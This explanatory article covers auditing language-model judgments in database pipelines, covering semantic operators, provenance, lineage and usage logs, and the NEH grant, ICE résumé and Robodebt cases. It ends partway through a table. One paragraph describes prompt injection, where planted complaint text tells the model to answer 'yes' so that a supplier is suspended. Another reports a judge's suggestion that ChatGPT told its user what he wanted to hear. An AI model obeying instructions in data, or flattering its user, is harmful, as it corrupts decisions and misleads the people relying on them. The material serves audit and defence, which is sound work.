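# Auditing model judgments in data pipelines with database provenance

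## How a model's judgment enters a query and drops out of sight

Many databases now let a person write a question in ordinary English, have a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) answer it for every record, and use the answers like any other data. The answers feed counts, charts and automatic decisions, often several steps later. Auditing them means finding out which results depend on a model's answer, what text the model was given, how often such answers are wrong, and what to undo when an answer is wrong. The main tool for this is database provenance, the tracking of which inputs produced which outputs.

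### Tables, queries and pipelines

A database keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table describes one thing, such as a customer complaint, and each column holds one kind of fact about it, such as the date or the text. A query is a request for data, usually written in a language called SQL, and its result is also a table. A join is a step in a query that combines rows from two tables. For example, if each complaint has a shipment number, a join can look up that number in a table of shipments to find out who supplied the goods. Companies usually chain queries and programs into a pipeline, in which each step reads tables that earlier steps wrote. The pipeline often ends in a dashboard, a page of figures and charts for people who have never seen the queries.

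Ordinary query conditions check stored values, such as whether the date is after 1 March or the country is France. Nobody can write a condition like this for "reports a safety hazard", because customers describe hazards in many ways, and a search for the word "fire" also returns "you should fire your courier".

### Semantic operators

A semantic operator is a database operation whose condition is written in ordinary language and whose outcome depends on a model's answers. A model judgment is one such answer, about a single row or pair of rows. A semantic filter keeps the rows for which the model answers yes. A map adds a column containing the model's answer for each row, such as a category, a score or a name from the text. A join pairs rows from two tables when the model judges that they belong together. An aggregate condenses many rows into one answer, such as a paragraph on what 500 customers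 disliked.

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation*, define the filter like this:

$$\sigma_{M(e)}(T) = \{\, t \in T \mid M(t, e) = \text{True} \,\}$$

Here T is the table, t is one of its rows, e is the condition in words and M is the model. The filter returns the rows t of T for which M(t, e) outputs "true". Each M(t, e) is one call to the model, so in the plain version a table of 10,000 rows requires 10,000 calls. The input to each call consists of a standing instruction, the condition e and the text of the row. Only the row's text changes from call to call.

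Although M is written as a mathematical function, its answer for a given row and condition can vary. Hou and colleagues point out that the answers vary with the structure of the prompt, the choice of model and its settings. They can also vary between runs, so a stored "yes" is only the answer the model gave on one occasion. Because of this variation between runs, *Bridging LLMs and Database Systems* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining several runs when evaluating these operators.

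Joins work the same way on pairs. *iPDB* (Kumarasinghe, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a query that matches processors with motherboards by asking the model whether a given processor is compatible with a given motherboard. Matching 10,000 complaints against 500 products one pair at a time would take five million calls.

The operators' names differ from system to system. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, found the same join under the names NLJoin and Merge. LOTUS, a research system with one of the fullest sets of operators, has `sem_filter`, `sem_map`, `sem_join` and `sem_agg`. Su, Zeng and colleagues leave aggregates out of their classification because an aggregate that returns free text does not return a table.

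The other three do return tables, so people can mix them freely with ordinary steps. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a table of four conference attendees and a request for the most influential man from a technical company. An ordinary condition on gender removes one person. The model removes another by judging that Procter & Gamble is not a technical company, then ranks the remaining two by influence, and an ordinary step keeps the top row. Someone who sees only the resulting name, Tim Cook, cannot tell that a model carried out two of the four steps.

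### How far this has spread

Semantic operators are now standard in data warehouses, the large databases that companies use for analysis. Snowflake's *2026 SQL improvements* (2026) includes AI functions that became generally available in January. A newer Snowflake model can process a whole table in one SQL statement, returning a category, a score or the probability that a statement is true. Snowflake's *Cortex AI Functions* lists this model as an open preview. An earlier sample query from Snowflake picks a department for each support ticket, rates the customer's frustration and assesses urgency. Databricks has a function that takes a prompt and returns text. ClickHouse offers classification, text generation and translation from SQL, and Microsoft's *AI functions in the azure_ai extension (Preview)* describes a function for the PostgreSQL database, `azure_ai.is_true()`, that evaluates how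 likely a statement is to be true.

During its preview, BigQuery's aggregate function `AI.AGG()` returned a paragraph for each group of records, which an analyst could read but an automated process could not easily use. In December 2026, Google made the function generally available with an option to return typed fields such as numbers, true-or-false values and lists, as Bacudo (2026) reported in *Google adds structured AI.AGG() output to BigQuery*. With this option, later queries can use an aggregate's output as easily as a filter's.

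Much of the recent growth comes from decision models, which return a choice, a score or a yes or no instead of prose. Kerner (2026) reports in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* that TypeSafe AI released one called Jev on 15 September 2026, and that Databricks, Snowflake and other data vendors had published support or instructions for it within about a month. Each answer comes with a confidence value, so a pipeline can store the answer in a column and use it to determine the next step.

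Model calls may also become part of the SQL standard, which an international committee writes by debating written change proposals (ISO/IEC JTC 1, *Database Languages*). The database company EDB reports in *AI Functions Reach the SQL Standard* that the committee is discussing functions for model inference (running a model on an input) and a proposal called AI_GENERATE. The title seems to overstate the progress shown in public records. EDB connects the subject with ISO/IEC 29075, a series of function libraries that the committee began in 2024, but the two parts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists as under development cover a general framework and statistical functions. The framework is at the committee draft stage and faces a further ballot before publication (ISO, 2026). Until there is a common syntax, anyone who searches a company's code for model calls has to know each vendor's names for them.

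### Ten thousand complaints

Suppose a company that sells household appliances has 10,000 customer complaints in a table and wants to know which suppliers ship dangerous goods. Each complaint carries the number of one shipment, and each shipment comes from one supplier. An analyst writes two statements, in which `LLM_TRUE` stands for whichever function the company's database provides:

```sql
CREATE TABLE hazards AS
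SELECT complaint_id, shipment_id
FROM complaints
WHERE LLM_TRUE('This complaint reports a safety hazard', complaint_text);

SELECT s.supplier,
       COUNT(*)      AS hazard_complaints,
       COUNT(*) >= 3 AS suspended
FROM hazards AS h
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.shipment_id = h.shipment_id
GROUP BY s.supplier;
```

The first statement is a semantic filter. The model judges that 1,200 of the 10,000 complaints report a safety hazard, and the database writes their complaint numbers to a new table called `hazards`. The second statement contains no model call. It joins those 1,200 rows to the shipments and counts them by supplier. A dashboard then lists every supplier with at least one hazard complaint. Any supplier with three or more gets a red mark, and the purchasing system suspends it.

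Complaint 4417 reads: "The kettle gets very hot on the outside and my son nearly touched it." Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is a hazard or normal for a kettle. The model assigns a probability of 0.56 that it is a hazard, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the complaint counts as a hazard complaint. The supplier, Northgate, already has two of these, both about frayed cables, so this one brings its total to three.

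| Place | What it holds | What has gone by then |
|---|---|---|
| The call to the model | Prompt, model and settings, text of the complaint, probability of 0.56 | Nothing |
| The `hazards` table | Complaint 4417, shipment 902 | The prompt, the model version, the text, the doubt |
| The query result | Northgate, 3, true | Which three complaints |
| The dashboard | A red mark beside Northgate | The count |

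The first thing lost is the model's uncertainty, and someone chose to discard it. Getting a probability takes one call. Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, calls choosing the cut-off the harder part, because it requires rows for which the company already knows the right answer. Snowflake suggests using the probabilities to decide which rows to act on automatically and which to send to a person. The analyst here neither saved the probabilities nor set up a way to send rows to a reviewer, so rows with probabilities of 0.56 and 0.99 were both recorded as "yes".

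Wording can also hide a model's judgment. *IMLane* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an AI data assistant for records that "may have fraudulent behavior". The assistant writes a query with the condition `is_fraud(data) = TRUE` and replies with "the fraudulent data records". Although the classifier in this example is a set of decision trees rather than a language model, the reply still presents possible fraud as fact.

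The model version is easy to lose because the query often doesn't contain it. The Databricks function takes only a prompt, and according to Databricks' *ai_gen function*, the company might replace the underlying model if a better one comes along. An analyst could run identical SQL in March and September and get judgments from two different models. Google Cloud recommends its managed functions where they fit, and a separate family, `AI.GENERATE`, for users who want control of the prompt and a wide choice of models. ISG Research makes a similar distinction across the industry, between functions built for one task and general ones that let the user choose the model, prompt and parameters. FlockMTL, an extension to the DuckDB database that Mhedhbi (2025) describes in *Beyond Quacking*, avoids some of this loss by making prompts and models named objects that the database stores alongside its tables.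 Someone would still have to record the model's answers.

It can also be hard to tell what text the model read. Model calls take time and cost money, so systems try to reduce both. Some put many rows into one prompt, though Zeng and colleagues warn that a row's position in the prompt can affect the answer. Others use a cascade, in which a cheaper model decides the easy rows and a stronger one decides the rest. The method of Hou and colleagues groups rows with similar text into clusters, has the model judge a sample from each cluster, and uses the sampled answers to vote on the remaining rows. If the vote is too close, it splits the cluster again or calls the model. This method needed between 1.28 and 355 times fewer calls than the leading alternatives, at comparable accuracy. With it, complaint 4417 might count as a hazard because similar complaints did, even though no model had judged its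 text against the question.

Provenance is a record of which inputs produced an output and how the query combined them. Someone at Northgate, or at the company, could use it to trace the red mark back to the kettle. The simplest kind, lineage, lists the tables, columns or rows that contributed. A richer kind, the provenance polynomial, also records how they were combined. Either kind can lead back to row 4417, but it can recover the prompt, the model version and the 0.56 only if somebody stored them.

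### Error, bias and manipulation

A judgment is wrong when it differs from what a competent person would decide from the same text and the same definition of a hazard. The kettle example shows why the definition must come first. Zeng and colleagues warn that vague prompts compound errors from one stage to the next, and they advise against using a model for any condition that an ordinary rule can express. A false "yes" can suspend a supplier, which will probably object, but a false "no" is one of 8,800 rows that never reach the `hazards` table, so nobody looking at the dashboard will notice it is missing.

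The rule of three can turn a small error rate into a large number of wrong suspensions. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of harmless complaints, independently of one another. A supplier with 20 harmless complaints and no real hazards has less than a 1% chance of getting three or more false "yes" answers, while a supplier with 200 has about a 76% chance. The model's error rate is the same for both suppliers, and the difference arises because the rule applies a fixed count regardless of how many complaints a supplier receives.

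Bias is error that affects some groups more than others. Perhaps a tenth of the harmless complaints reached the company through machine translation, and the model gives a false "yes" to 8% of those and to 1% of the others. The overall false "yes" rate is 1.7%, which may look acceptable in a report, but suppliers whose customers write in other languages face a rate eight times that of their competitors. An auditor will see this difference only by measuring the groups separately.

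Manipulation means that somebody wrote text to steer the model. For example, a rival might file three harmless complaints, each with a line telling the model to answer "yes". This is prompt injection, in which the model treats part of the data as an instruction, and it would not work on a clerk. Inventing three reports of exploding toasters would be ordinary fraud, because it would deceive the company whether a model or a clerk read them. Three rows are enough to suspend a supplier, but they barely change the overall error rate. A random check of 200 of the 10,000 complaints would have about a 6% chance of including any of the three.

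## Three government cases of a hidden automated step

Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 holders of US humanities grants received letters ending their funding. The money, over $100 million in all, came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, archives and public programmes. Many of these grants were listed for termination because ChatGPT had answered "Yes" to a question about a short description of the project. The letters did not mention ChatGPT, and the official named on them did not know that anyone had used it.

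Most of what the public knows about this comes from two lawsuits, which the court combined. Judge McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026) declared all the terminations unlawful. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) has more detail about the spreadsheets. It is one side's account, although the government admitted several of its central points.

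### From staff ratings to one "Yes"

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end, as far as the law allowed, grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A". For example, they rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" because it discussed racial discrimination and the taking of land. McMahon found that this review did not itself end any grants.

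On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office attached to the White House, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in grant administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The next day the agency sent the two men the staff ratings.

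According to the American Council of Learned Societies, staff had rated 1,162 grants "N/A", meaning they saw no risk of a connection with the banned subjects. Fox gave ChatGPT the description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer in under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. This was a semantic filter run from a spreadsheet, with one model judgment per row.

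The government admitted that Fox gave ChatGPT no definition of DEI and was unsure how it interpreted the term. Fox and Cavanaugh did not look at the grant applications, so ChatGPT based each answer on only a few sentences in a spreadsheet cell. The words "at all" set a very low threshold. They served the same purpose as the 0.5 cut-off for the kettle complaint, but nobody could have said where the threshold was.

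McMahon quotes many of the answers. ChatGPT said "Yes" to an edition of surviving Roman laws because the edition would help people understand Roman history and law. It also said "Yes" to saving tapes of Boston Pops concerts and to a museum of ornamental metalwork. For a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes, it summarised the project correctly and then added "#DEI" without giving a reason. That answer was about 180 characters long, so even a simple length check would have flagged it for review. It also began with "This description", a phrase that the prompt, as the plaintiffs quote it, told ChatGPT to avoid.

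Two grants for veterans' programmes make a more serious comparison. ChatGPT returned "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, with the explanation that it would recognise their contributions. It returned "No" for a programme in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature, with the explanation that the programme "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the veterans' ethnicity made the difference. The two descriptions also differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled test. Resubmitting the first description without the word "Chinese" would be a better test. Still, Fox's testimony also suggests that ethnicity mattered. Asked why a documentary about the 1873 Colfax Massacre counted as DEI, Fox replied that it was "focused on a singular race".

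McMahon also suggests that ChatGPT may have guessed what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. The ruling contains no direct evidence of this, and the undefined phrase "relate at all" could alone explain many of the odd answers.

### What the rationale column kept

Fox then merged the two sources. He marked "Yes" for every grant that staff had flagged, whatever its rating, so a "low" now looked the same as a "high". He added the grants for which ChatGPT had answered "Yes". In the resulting spreadsheet, 1,057 grants had a "Yes" in the column headed "Yes/No DEI?".

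| Group of grants | Number | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rated "N/A" by staff and sent to ChatGPT | 1,162 | American Council of Learned Societies |
| Marked "Yes" after the merger | 1,057 | Both |
| Flagged by neither staff nor ChatGPT, but reviewed anyway | About 400 | American Council of Learned Societies |
| On the lists to cancel | About 1,477 | McMahon |
| Spared | About 40 | Both |

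The 1,057 grants include ones that staff had flagged, which were never among the 1,162, so dividing 1,057 by 1,162 would not show how often ChatGPT said "Yes". The ruling is easy to misread on this point because, after listing ChatGPT's strangest answers, it states that 1,057 grants were identified "in this manner".

For each "Yes", the spreadsheet had an entry in a column headed "DEI Rationale". According to the American Council of Learned Societies, the entry was either a note that NEH had identified DEI involvement or ChatGPT's explanation, word for word. The column was a crude form of provenance, because someone who knew what the two kinds of entry meant could tell whether each "Yes" came from the staff or from ChatGPT, and could count each group.

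But a reader had to know that already, because the column did not name ChatGPT and a sentence about a project's "inclusivity" could easily pass for an official's comment. The column also left out the prompt, the staff's original rating and the staff's reasons.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, did not know that the rationales came from ChatGPT. McMahon found that nobody had told him how they were produced, and the plaintiffs say nobody else at the agency knew either. McDonald could still see that some of them made no sense. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that projects should keep their money wherever the rationale itself showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the advice. McDonald later testified that the rationale for one project, which would digitise old anatomy books with paper flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant".

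A "No" from ChatGPT did little to protect a grant. The plaintiffs state that Fox and Cavanaugh also reviewed about 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged, and presumed them wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's priorities. So a grant that ChatGPT wrongly labelled "Yes" might have lost its funding even if the answer had been "No". Tracing a result back to a model's answer shows that the answer was used, but not that a different answer would have changed the result.

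The letters to grant holders gave none of this history. One version stated that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and cited an order about shrinking the federal bureaucracy. Fox sent the letters from an address outside the agency's usual system, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Some plaintiffs suspected another motive and contended that the government wanted the money for a proposed "National Garden of American Heroes", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. A rationale column cannot settle what the motive was, because it holds only the reasons that someone recorded.

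### How the plaintiffs reconstructed the process

When the case began, the government gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision. Judge McMahon found that they did not show how anyone had chosen the grants, and they did not mention keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025 she ruled that the record was incomplete, and the government then produced about 3,700 more documents.

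One of these was the spreadsheet in which Fox had saved the ChatGPT prompts and answers. The prompts filled rows 2 to 1,163 of one sheet, one for each of the 1,162 grants, with the answers in the same rows. The plaintiffs could therefore look up a grant, see its prompt and answer, and find the same sentence in the later list of grants to cancel. Lawyers showed both spreadsheets to McDonald, who agreed that Fox appeared to have copied the text from one into the other. The plaintiffs were doing a join by hand, which worked because Fox had pasted the answers without editing them. If Fox had pasted only the word "Yes", the saved answers would still have shown what ChatGPT decided, but linking them to the final list would have taken more guesswork.

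Nobody had designed this spreadsheet as an audit log. Fox and Cavanaugh also used Signal, a messaging app, which automatically deleted some of their messages. McMahon declined to penalise the government for this, partly because the plaintiffs had enough evidence to win without the messages. Neither the ruling nor the plaintiffs' statement gives the version of ChatGPT, so an outsider working from them could repeat the question but might be using a different model.

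The extra documents changed the case. At an early stage in 2025, before the plaintiffs could demand internal papers, Judge McMahon was not persuaded that they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without legal authority. By May 2026 she held that they had proved it. The emails and sworn testimony about who made the decisions mattered most to that finding, while the ChatGPT spreadsheet mattered more for showing how the grants were chosen.

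### Why the court would not blame ChatGPT

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. Ending grants because of the opinions they seemed to express, or because the previous administration had awarded them, violated the right to free speech. Choosing which grants to end by race, religion, sex and similar traits violated the guarantee of equal protection. DOGE also had no legal power over the grants.

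On free speech, the government argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, decided what a "Yes" would lead to and copied the answers into its own lists. Fox had called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had saved after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it. Fox had also defended particular answers under oath, including one about a film on Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

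The equal protection part of the ruling likewise treats a model's classifications as the government's own once officials adopt them as part of an official action. McMahon compared the government's excuse to that of lawyers who file briefs citing cases a chatbot made up. The comparison is a little loose, since those lawyers usually didn't know the cases were false, while Fox testified to agreeing with some of the answers. If anything, this difference weakens the government's position.

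The section of the ruling on whether all the grant holders could sue together may be the most useful to auditors. The government said they could not, because the court would have to check grant by grant whether the DEI label was right. McMahon answered that this did not matter, because the label put a grant on the list whether or not it was right, and the injury came from using it for that purpose. A model that classified every project perfectly would have produced the same violation. An auditor who measured only ChatGPT's error rate would have found the whaling exhibit and the Boston Pops tapes, and might have recommended a better prompt, which would have made the selection more accurate but still unlawful.

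McMahon ordered the government to withdraw all the termination letters and notify every affected grant holder, but did not order it to pay the money immediately. The ruling comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it, and the government had the right to appeal.

### Recruits with "officer" on their résumés

The second case is much less well documented. In January 2026 NBC News reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had sent some new recruits to the wrong training course during its 2025 hiring drive. Recruits with police experience could take a four-week online course, while the others were supposed to spend eight weeks at an academy in Georgia. An AI tool scanned résumés to tell the two groups apart. It reportedly treated the word "officer" as a sign of police experience, so it classed as experienced people who had been compliance officers or had only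 written that they hoped to become ICE officers.

This account comes from two law enforcement officials whom NBC News did not name. They said the agency discovered the mistake in the autumn, more than a month into the drive, and began checking résumés by hand.

Nobody has said publicly what kind of tool it was. A plain keyword search would make this mistake because it matches words regardless of their meaning. A language model can usually tell a compliance officer from a police officer, but it might fail if it saw only a list of job titles or if the question was badly worded. The case is therefore better evidence of how such a mistake can stay hidden than of how often language models misread résumés. If a recruit's file shows only "four-week course", a supervisor has no reason to suspect that the choice of course came from one word on a résumé.

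How staff could find the affected recruits would also depend on what records the agency had kept. If it had stored the tool's answer beside each name, they could list everyone the tool had classed as experienced and check those people first. Otherwise, they would have to reread the résumé of everyone who took the short course.

### Robodebt

The Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The scheme's automated step was a division that anyone could have checked with a calculator, and it did not involve a language model.

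Australian welfare recipients had to report their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's payment depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office instead held the total that each employer had paid a person over a period of work, often a whole year. The government compared the two sets of records by computer and asked the recipient to explain any discrepancy. If the recipient did not reply, or could not supply details such as old payslips, the system spread the tax office's total evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

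Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year. She earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then gets no shifts for the other sixteen, when she claims benefits and correctly reports that she earned nothing. Averaging turns her correct total of A$26,000 for the year into A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, though she didn't earn that amount in any of them. She therefore appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she claimed benefits.

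Officials used to investigate mismatches like this by hand, for example by asking employers for payroll records. Robodebt moved most of that work to recipients, some of whom had to find payslips that were several years old.

Recipients could see very little of the calculation. The first letters asked them to check or confirm their income online and did not explain averaging. Confirming a correct yearly total could trigger the averaging. The debt notice then gave an amount to repay, with little to show that it was based on estimated fortnightly income. Recipients had to work out what the system had done before they could dispute the debt.

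In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government conceded that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. The following year it announced refunds for about 470,000 debts.

Robodebt would have been the easiest of the three cases to audit. The rule was fixed, so the same inputs always produced the same debt. A column marking each fortnight's income as "payslip" or "averaged" would have identified every doubtful figure. ChatGPT's answers about the grants were harder to check because nobody had written down the rule it was supposed to apply.

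### What an auditor would have had to ask

| Question | Humanities grants | ICE résumés | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which results came from the automated step? | Each "Yes" with ChatGPT's text as its rationale | Recruits whom the tool classed as experienced | Each debt that included averaged income |
| What information did the step use? | A short project description | The résumé, or perhaps only part of it | Total pay and dates of employment |
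| What rule did it apply? | Whether the project related "at all" to an undefined term | Not publicly known | Equal division across fortnights |
| What would have settled a doubtful case? | An agreed definition and the full application | Confirmation from a former employer | Payslips or payroll records |
| Would a correct answer have changed the outcome? | Perhaps not, since unflagged grants were also at risk | Yes, the recruit would have taken the longer course | Often, because the debt would have shrunk or disappeared |
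| Was the government entitled to decide this way? | No, even if every label had been right | Probably, if the tool had worked | No, not on averaging alone |

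## Finding every model call and recording what it decided

The lawyers in the humanities grants case could trace terminations to ChatGPT because Fox happened to save its answers. A company auditing its own pipelines can search more systematically, working backwards from a dashboard through every query behind it, and forwards from the records of model use to whatever used the answers. Each search misses calls that the other finds, so the auditor compares the two lists.

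### Working backwards from a dashboard

To explain the red mark beside Northgate, an auditor first finds the query that fills the dashboard, then the tables it reads, then the statement that wrote each table. The auditor keeps tracing back until every path reaches outside data, such as submissions from the complaint form, and checks each statement for a model function. Here the path runs from the dashboard to `hazards` to `complaints`, and the statement that wrote `hazards` contains the call to `LLM_TRUE`.

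Many warehouses can trace most of this path automatically. Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog* describes a graph that connects source tables, the queries and jobs that transform them, and the dashboards that use the results, with column-level detail where possible. Users who lack permission to see a table see a masked node instead and cannot trace the path past it, so the auditor needs broad access before starting.

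Lineage software gets its information from two places. It can parse the text of each SQL statement, look up the table and column names in the database's catalogue, and note which ones the statement reads and writes. It can also collect metadata about jobs, such as when a job ran and which tables it touched. OpenLineage is an open standard for sending such metadata from different tools to one place. Anyscale's *From Unity Catalog to MLflow* announces a lineage product built on it for Ray, a system that spreads Python programs over many machines. A shortened OpenLineage record for the job that wrote `hazards` might look like this:

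```json
{
  "eventType": "COMPLETE",
  "eventTime": "2026-12-01T02:14:09Z",
  "run": {"runId": "7c1e..."},
  "job": {"namespace": "support", "name": "find_hazards"},
  "inputs": [{"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "complaints"}],
  "outputs": [{"namespace": "warehouse", "name": "hazards"}]
}
```

Linking each job's outputs to the inputs of other jobs produces the graph. This record shows that `hazards` came from `complaints`, but not that a model chose the rows. The auditor needs the SQL text to see that, and a tool can attach it to the record as an extra field.

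Column lineage can mislead for a semantic filter. The two columns in `hazards` are copies of the complaint and shipment numbers. The complaint text determined which rows were included, but the table doesn't contain that text. Zhao (2025), in *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations*, distinguishes direct from indirect influence. Roughly, an input value has direct influence if any change to it would change the output, and indirect influence if some particular change would alter or remove the output. The complaint text has only indirect influence on the complaint number in `hazards`. A tool that follows only copied values would show no link between the two, so the auditor has to read each statement's conditions as well as its list of columns.

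### Where the trail breaks

A user-defined function is code that someone at the company has named and stored for use in queries. If a colleague puts `LLM_TRUE` inside a function called `is_hazard`, a search for the vendor's function name will not find the queries that call `is_hazard`. Databricks lists the queries that call a user-defined function, but doesn't trace the tables or functions that its code refers to. It also records nothing for functions written in SQL when an `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `MERGE` statement uses them. Auditors can avoid much of this problem by searching the definitions first. They list every function and view whose code calls a model, add every function and view that uses one already on the list, and repeat until the list stops growing. Then they search the queries for all of those names.

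Databricks also leaves temporary tables out of the lineage graph and connects the permanent tables on either side. If the analyst had made `hazards` temporary and saved the supplier counts, the graph would link `complaints` and `shipments` directly to the counts. Renaming a table breaks its lineage too.

Notebooks, which mix code with its results, often pass data between several programming libraries. In Zhao's example, moving a table from pandas to NumPy, two Python libraries, replaces the column names with position numbers. Software that tracks columns by name then loses them. Cloudera states that its lineage tool, Octopai, does not cover notebooks in Scala or R when a company uses Hive Metastore, an older kind of catalogue.

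Model calls are even harder to find when people work in spreadsheets. If someone exports the complaints, pastes them into a chatbot, copies the answers back and uploads the file, the warehouse's lineage will begin at the upload. In a warehouse, the lineage of Fox's list of grants would have begun there too. Zhao describes building dependency graphs outside Python, such as for spreadsheets, as an open research problem. Databricks lets users register outside sources and tools by hand, but they have to remember to do it.

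Even inside the warehouse, a missing lineage link is weak evidence that two tables are unconnected. Microsoft, which sells Databricks on its cloud, warns that Databricks' lineage tables omit some reads and writes because the software cannot always infer lineage.

### Working forwards from usage and billing logs

Providers charge for model calls, so they log even those hidden inside a function. The auditor lists every account through which the company pays for a model, then finds out what each account's logs contain. In the procedure in Databricks' *Migration Guide*, an administrator turns on usage tracking for all older endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests), then lists which ones receive traffic, from which workspaces and from whom.

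Snowflake's *AI Governance* describes figures only for Cortex Code, its coding assistant, and Cortex Agents, which carry out tasks using a company's data. AI functions called inside queries are recorded in a separate log, which Snowflake's *CORTEX_AI_FUNCTIONS_USAGE_HISTORY view* describes. The log gives the query, user, function, model, cost and number of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The figures are hourly totals, so a query running from 5:30 to 8:30 has four entries. If the hazard filter finished within one clock hour, all 10,000 complaints would share a single entry, which would not include the prompt, answers or complaint numbers. The model name would also be blank if the analyst had not specified a model.

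Snowflake records requests that programs send directly to the model service, rather than through SQL, in a separate view, *CORTEX_REST_API_USAGE_HISTORY*. When a company runs models in its own Snowflake warehouse, Snowflake merges repeated calls within one query into a single row.

Databricks' *Track model usage* describes a more detailed log. It has one record per call, with the user, model, time and tokens, and it labels calls from the SQL function `ai_query`. The hazard filter could leave 10,000 records, but none would contain the complaint's text or number, so an auditor could count the calls but not pick out the one about the kettle. An auditor could also start with Databricks' billing records, where the costs of most AI functions appear under "batch inference", according to *AI関数を使用したデータの拡充*, the company's Japanese guide to enriching data with these functions.

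Databricks also has inference tables, which store the full request and response, so an auditor could find the kettle call by searching for the complaint's words. It is less clear when SQL calls reach these tables. Databricks' *Query foundation and embedding models* rules them out for `ai_query` batch work sent through Unity Gateway, the company's control point for model traffic. But a Databricks employee, answering Andreyai's question on a Databricks forum, wrote that batch requests are logged if they go to a serving endpoint with inference tables turned on. The two statements probably concern different routes to a model. The easiest way to settle it is to run an invented complaint through the real query and look for it in the log.

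Even a working inference table can have gaps. Databricks' *Monitor served models using AI Gateway-enabled inference tables* states that the log leaves out the text of any request or response over 1 MiB (about a million characters of plain English). Delivery is "best effort" for some kinds of model, and the table may contain only a sample of the requests.

Google's *Class GenAiFunctionStats* describes BigQuery's statistics for each AI function in a query, including the number of rows that failed and up to five different error messages. If a function returns NULL for a failed row, an SQL filter drops that row just as it drops a "no", so a complaint about a fire could be missing from the results because the model service was busy.

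| Log | What one entry covers | Prompt and answer | Link to a table row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake, AI functions | One function and model in a query, per hour | No | No |
| Databricks, usage table | One call | No | No |
| Databricks, inference table | One request | Yes, up to the size limit | Only by matching the text |
| BigQuery, function statistics | One function in a query | Error messages only | No |

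These logs also expire. Snowflake's log of AI functions begins on 5 January 2026 and goes back at most 365 days. Snowflake's *AI cost management and governance* lists two older logs whose data ends on 21 November 2025, so none of the three covers the six weeks in between. By default, Databricks keeps records for 395 days in the lineage tables that auditors can query, though its lineage graph keeps records from September 2024 onwards indefinitely. Disputes can last longer than these periods. For example, the Australian government conceded the central point about Robodebt four years after the scheme began. A company that may have to explain old decisions should regularly copy the logs to its own storage.

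A model can also affect a result by writing the query. Apache Airflow's *Natural language to SQL* describes a pipeline step that turns a request in English into SQL, which a later step can run. The usual log records the model, the tokens and the number of requests. It includes the SQL only in a detailed debugging mode, cut to 500 characters. The generated query may contain no model function, so the auditor also has to search the company's pipeline definitions for steps like this.

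### Comparing the two lists

The backward search lists the statements that contain model calls and feed a dashboard, while the forward search lists the calls that somebody paid for. Snowflake's log contains the ID of each query, so an auditor can join it to the company's query history. On other platforms, the auditor may have to match the records by user, model and time.

| Where the call appears | Likely explanation | Next step |
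|---|---|---|
| Both lists | An ordinary query with a model function | Start recording its judgments |
| Backward search only | The query ran before the log began, reused a stored result or used an account the auditor has not found | Check the run dates, cache records and other accounts |
| Usage logs only | A notebook, a stored function, an outside program or a test that nobody used | Ask the user, and look for tables written soon afterwards |
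| Neither list | Someone used a personal chatbot account | Interview staff and inspect uploaded files |

An auditor can check BigQuery's job log to see whether a query's whole result came from a cache of earlier results. There may be no technical evidence for the last row of the table.

Token totals can reveal problems with calls that appear on both lists. If each complaint and its instructions average 500 tokens together, one run of the hazard filter should use about 5 million input tokens. A logged total of 1 million suggests that most complaints never reached that model, perhaps because a cheaper model or a cache supplied the answers. A total of 10 million suggests that the query ran twice, and someone should check which run produced the answers in `hazards`.

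### The judgment table

Usage logs rarely connect an answer to a table row, so the company needs its own judgment table, which stores one row for each model judgment. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) proposes something similar for a database of AI agents' work records. The database would store each judgment with the text the model evaluated, the records that support the answer, the model and the criterion. If the model or the criterion changes, the company can use these fields to find the judgments it needs to repeat.

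For the hazard filter, the columns could be as follows:

| Column | Entry for complaint 4417 | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| `judgment_id` | 88017 | Other tables can refer to this judgment |
| `query_id` | q-5521 | Links the judgment to the usage log |
| `row_id` | 4417 | Identifies the complaint |
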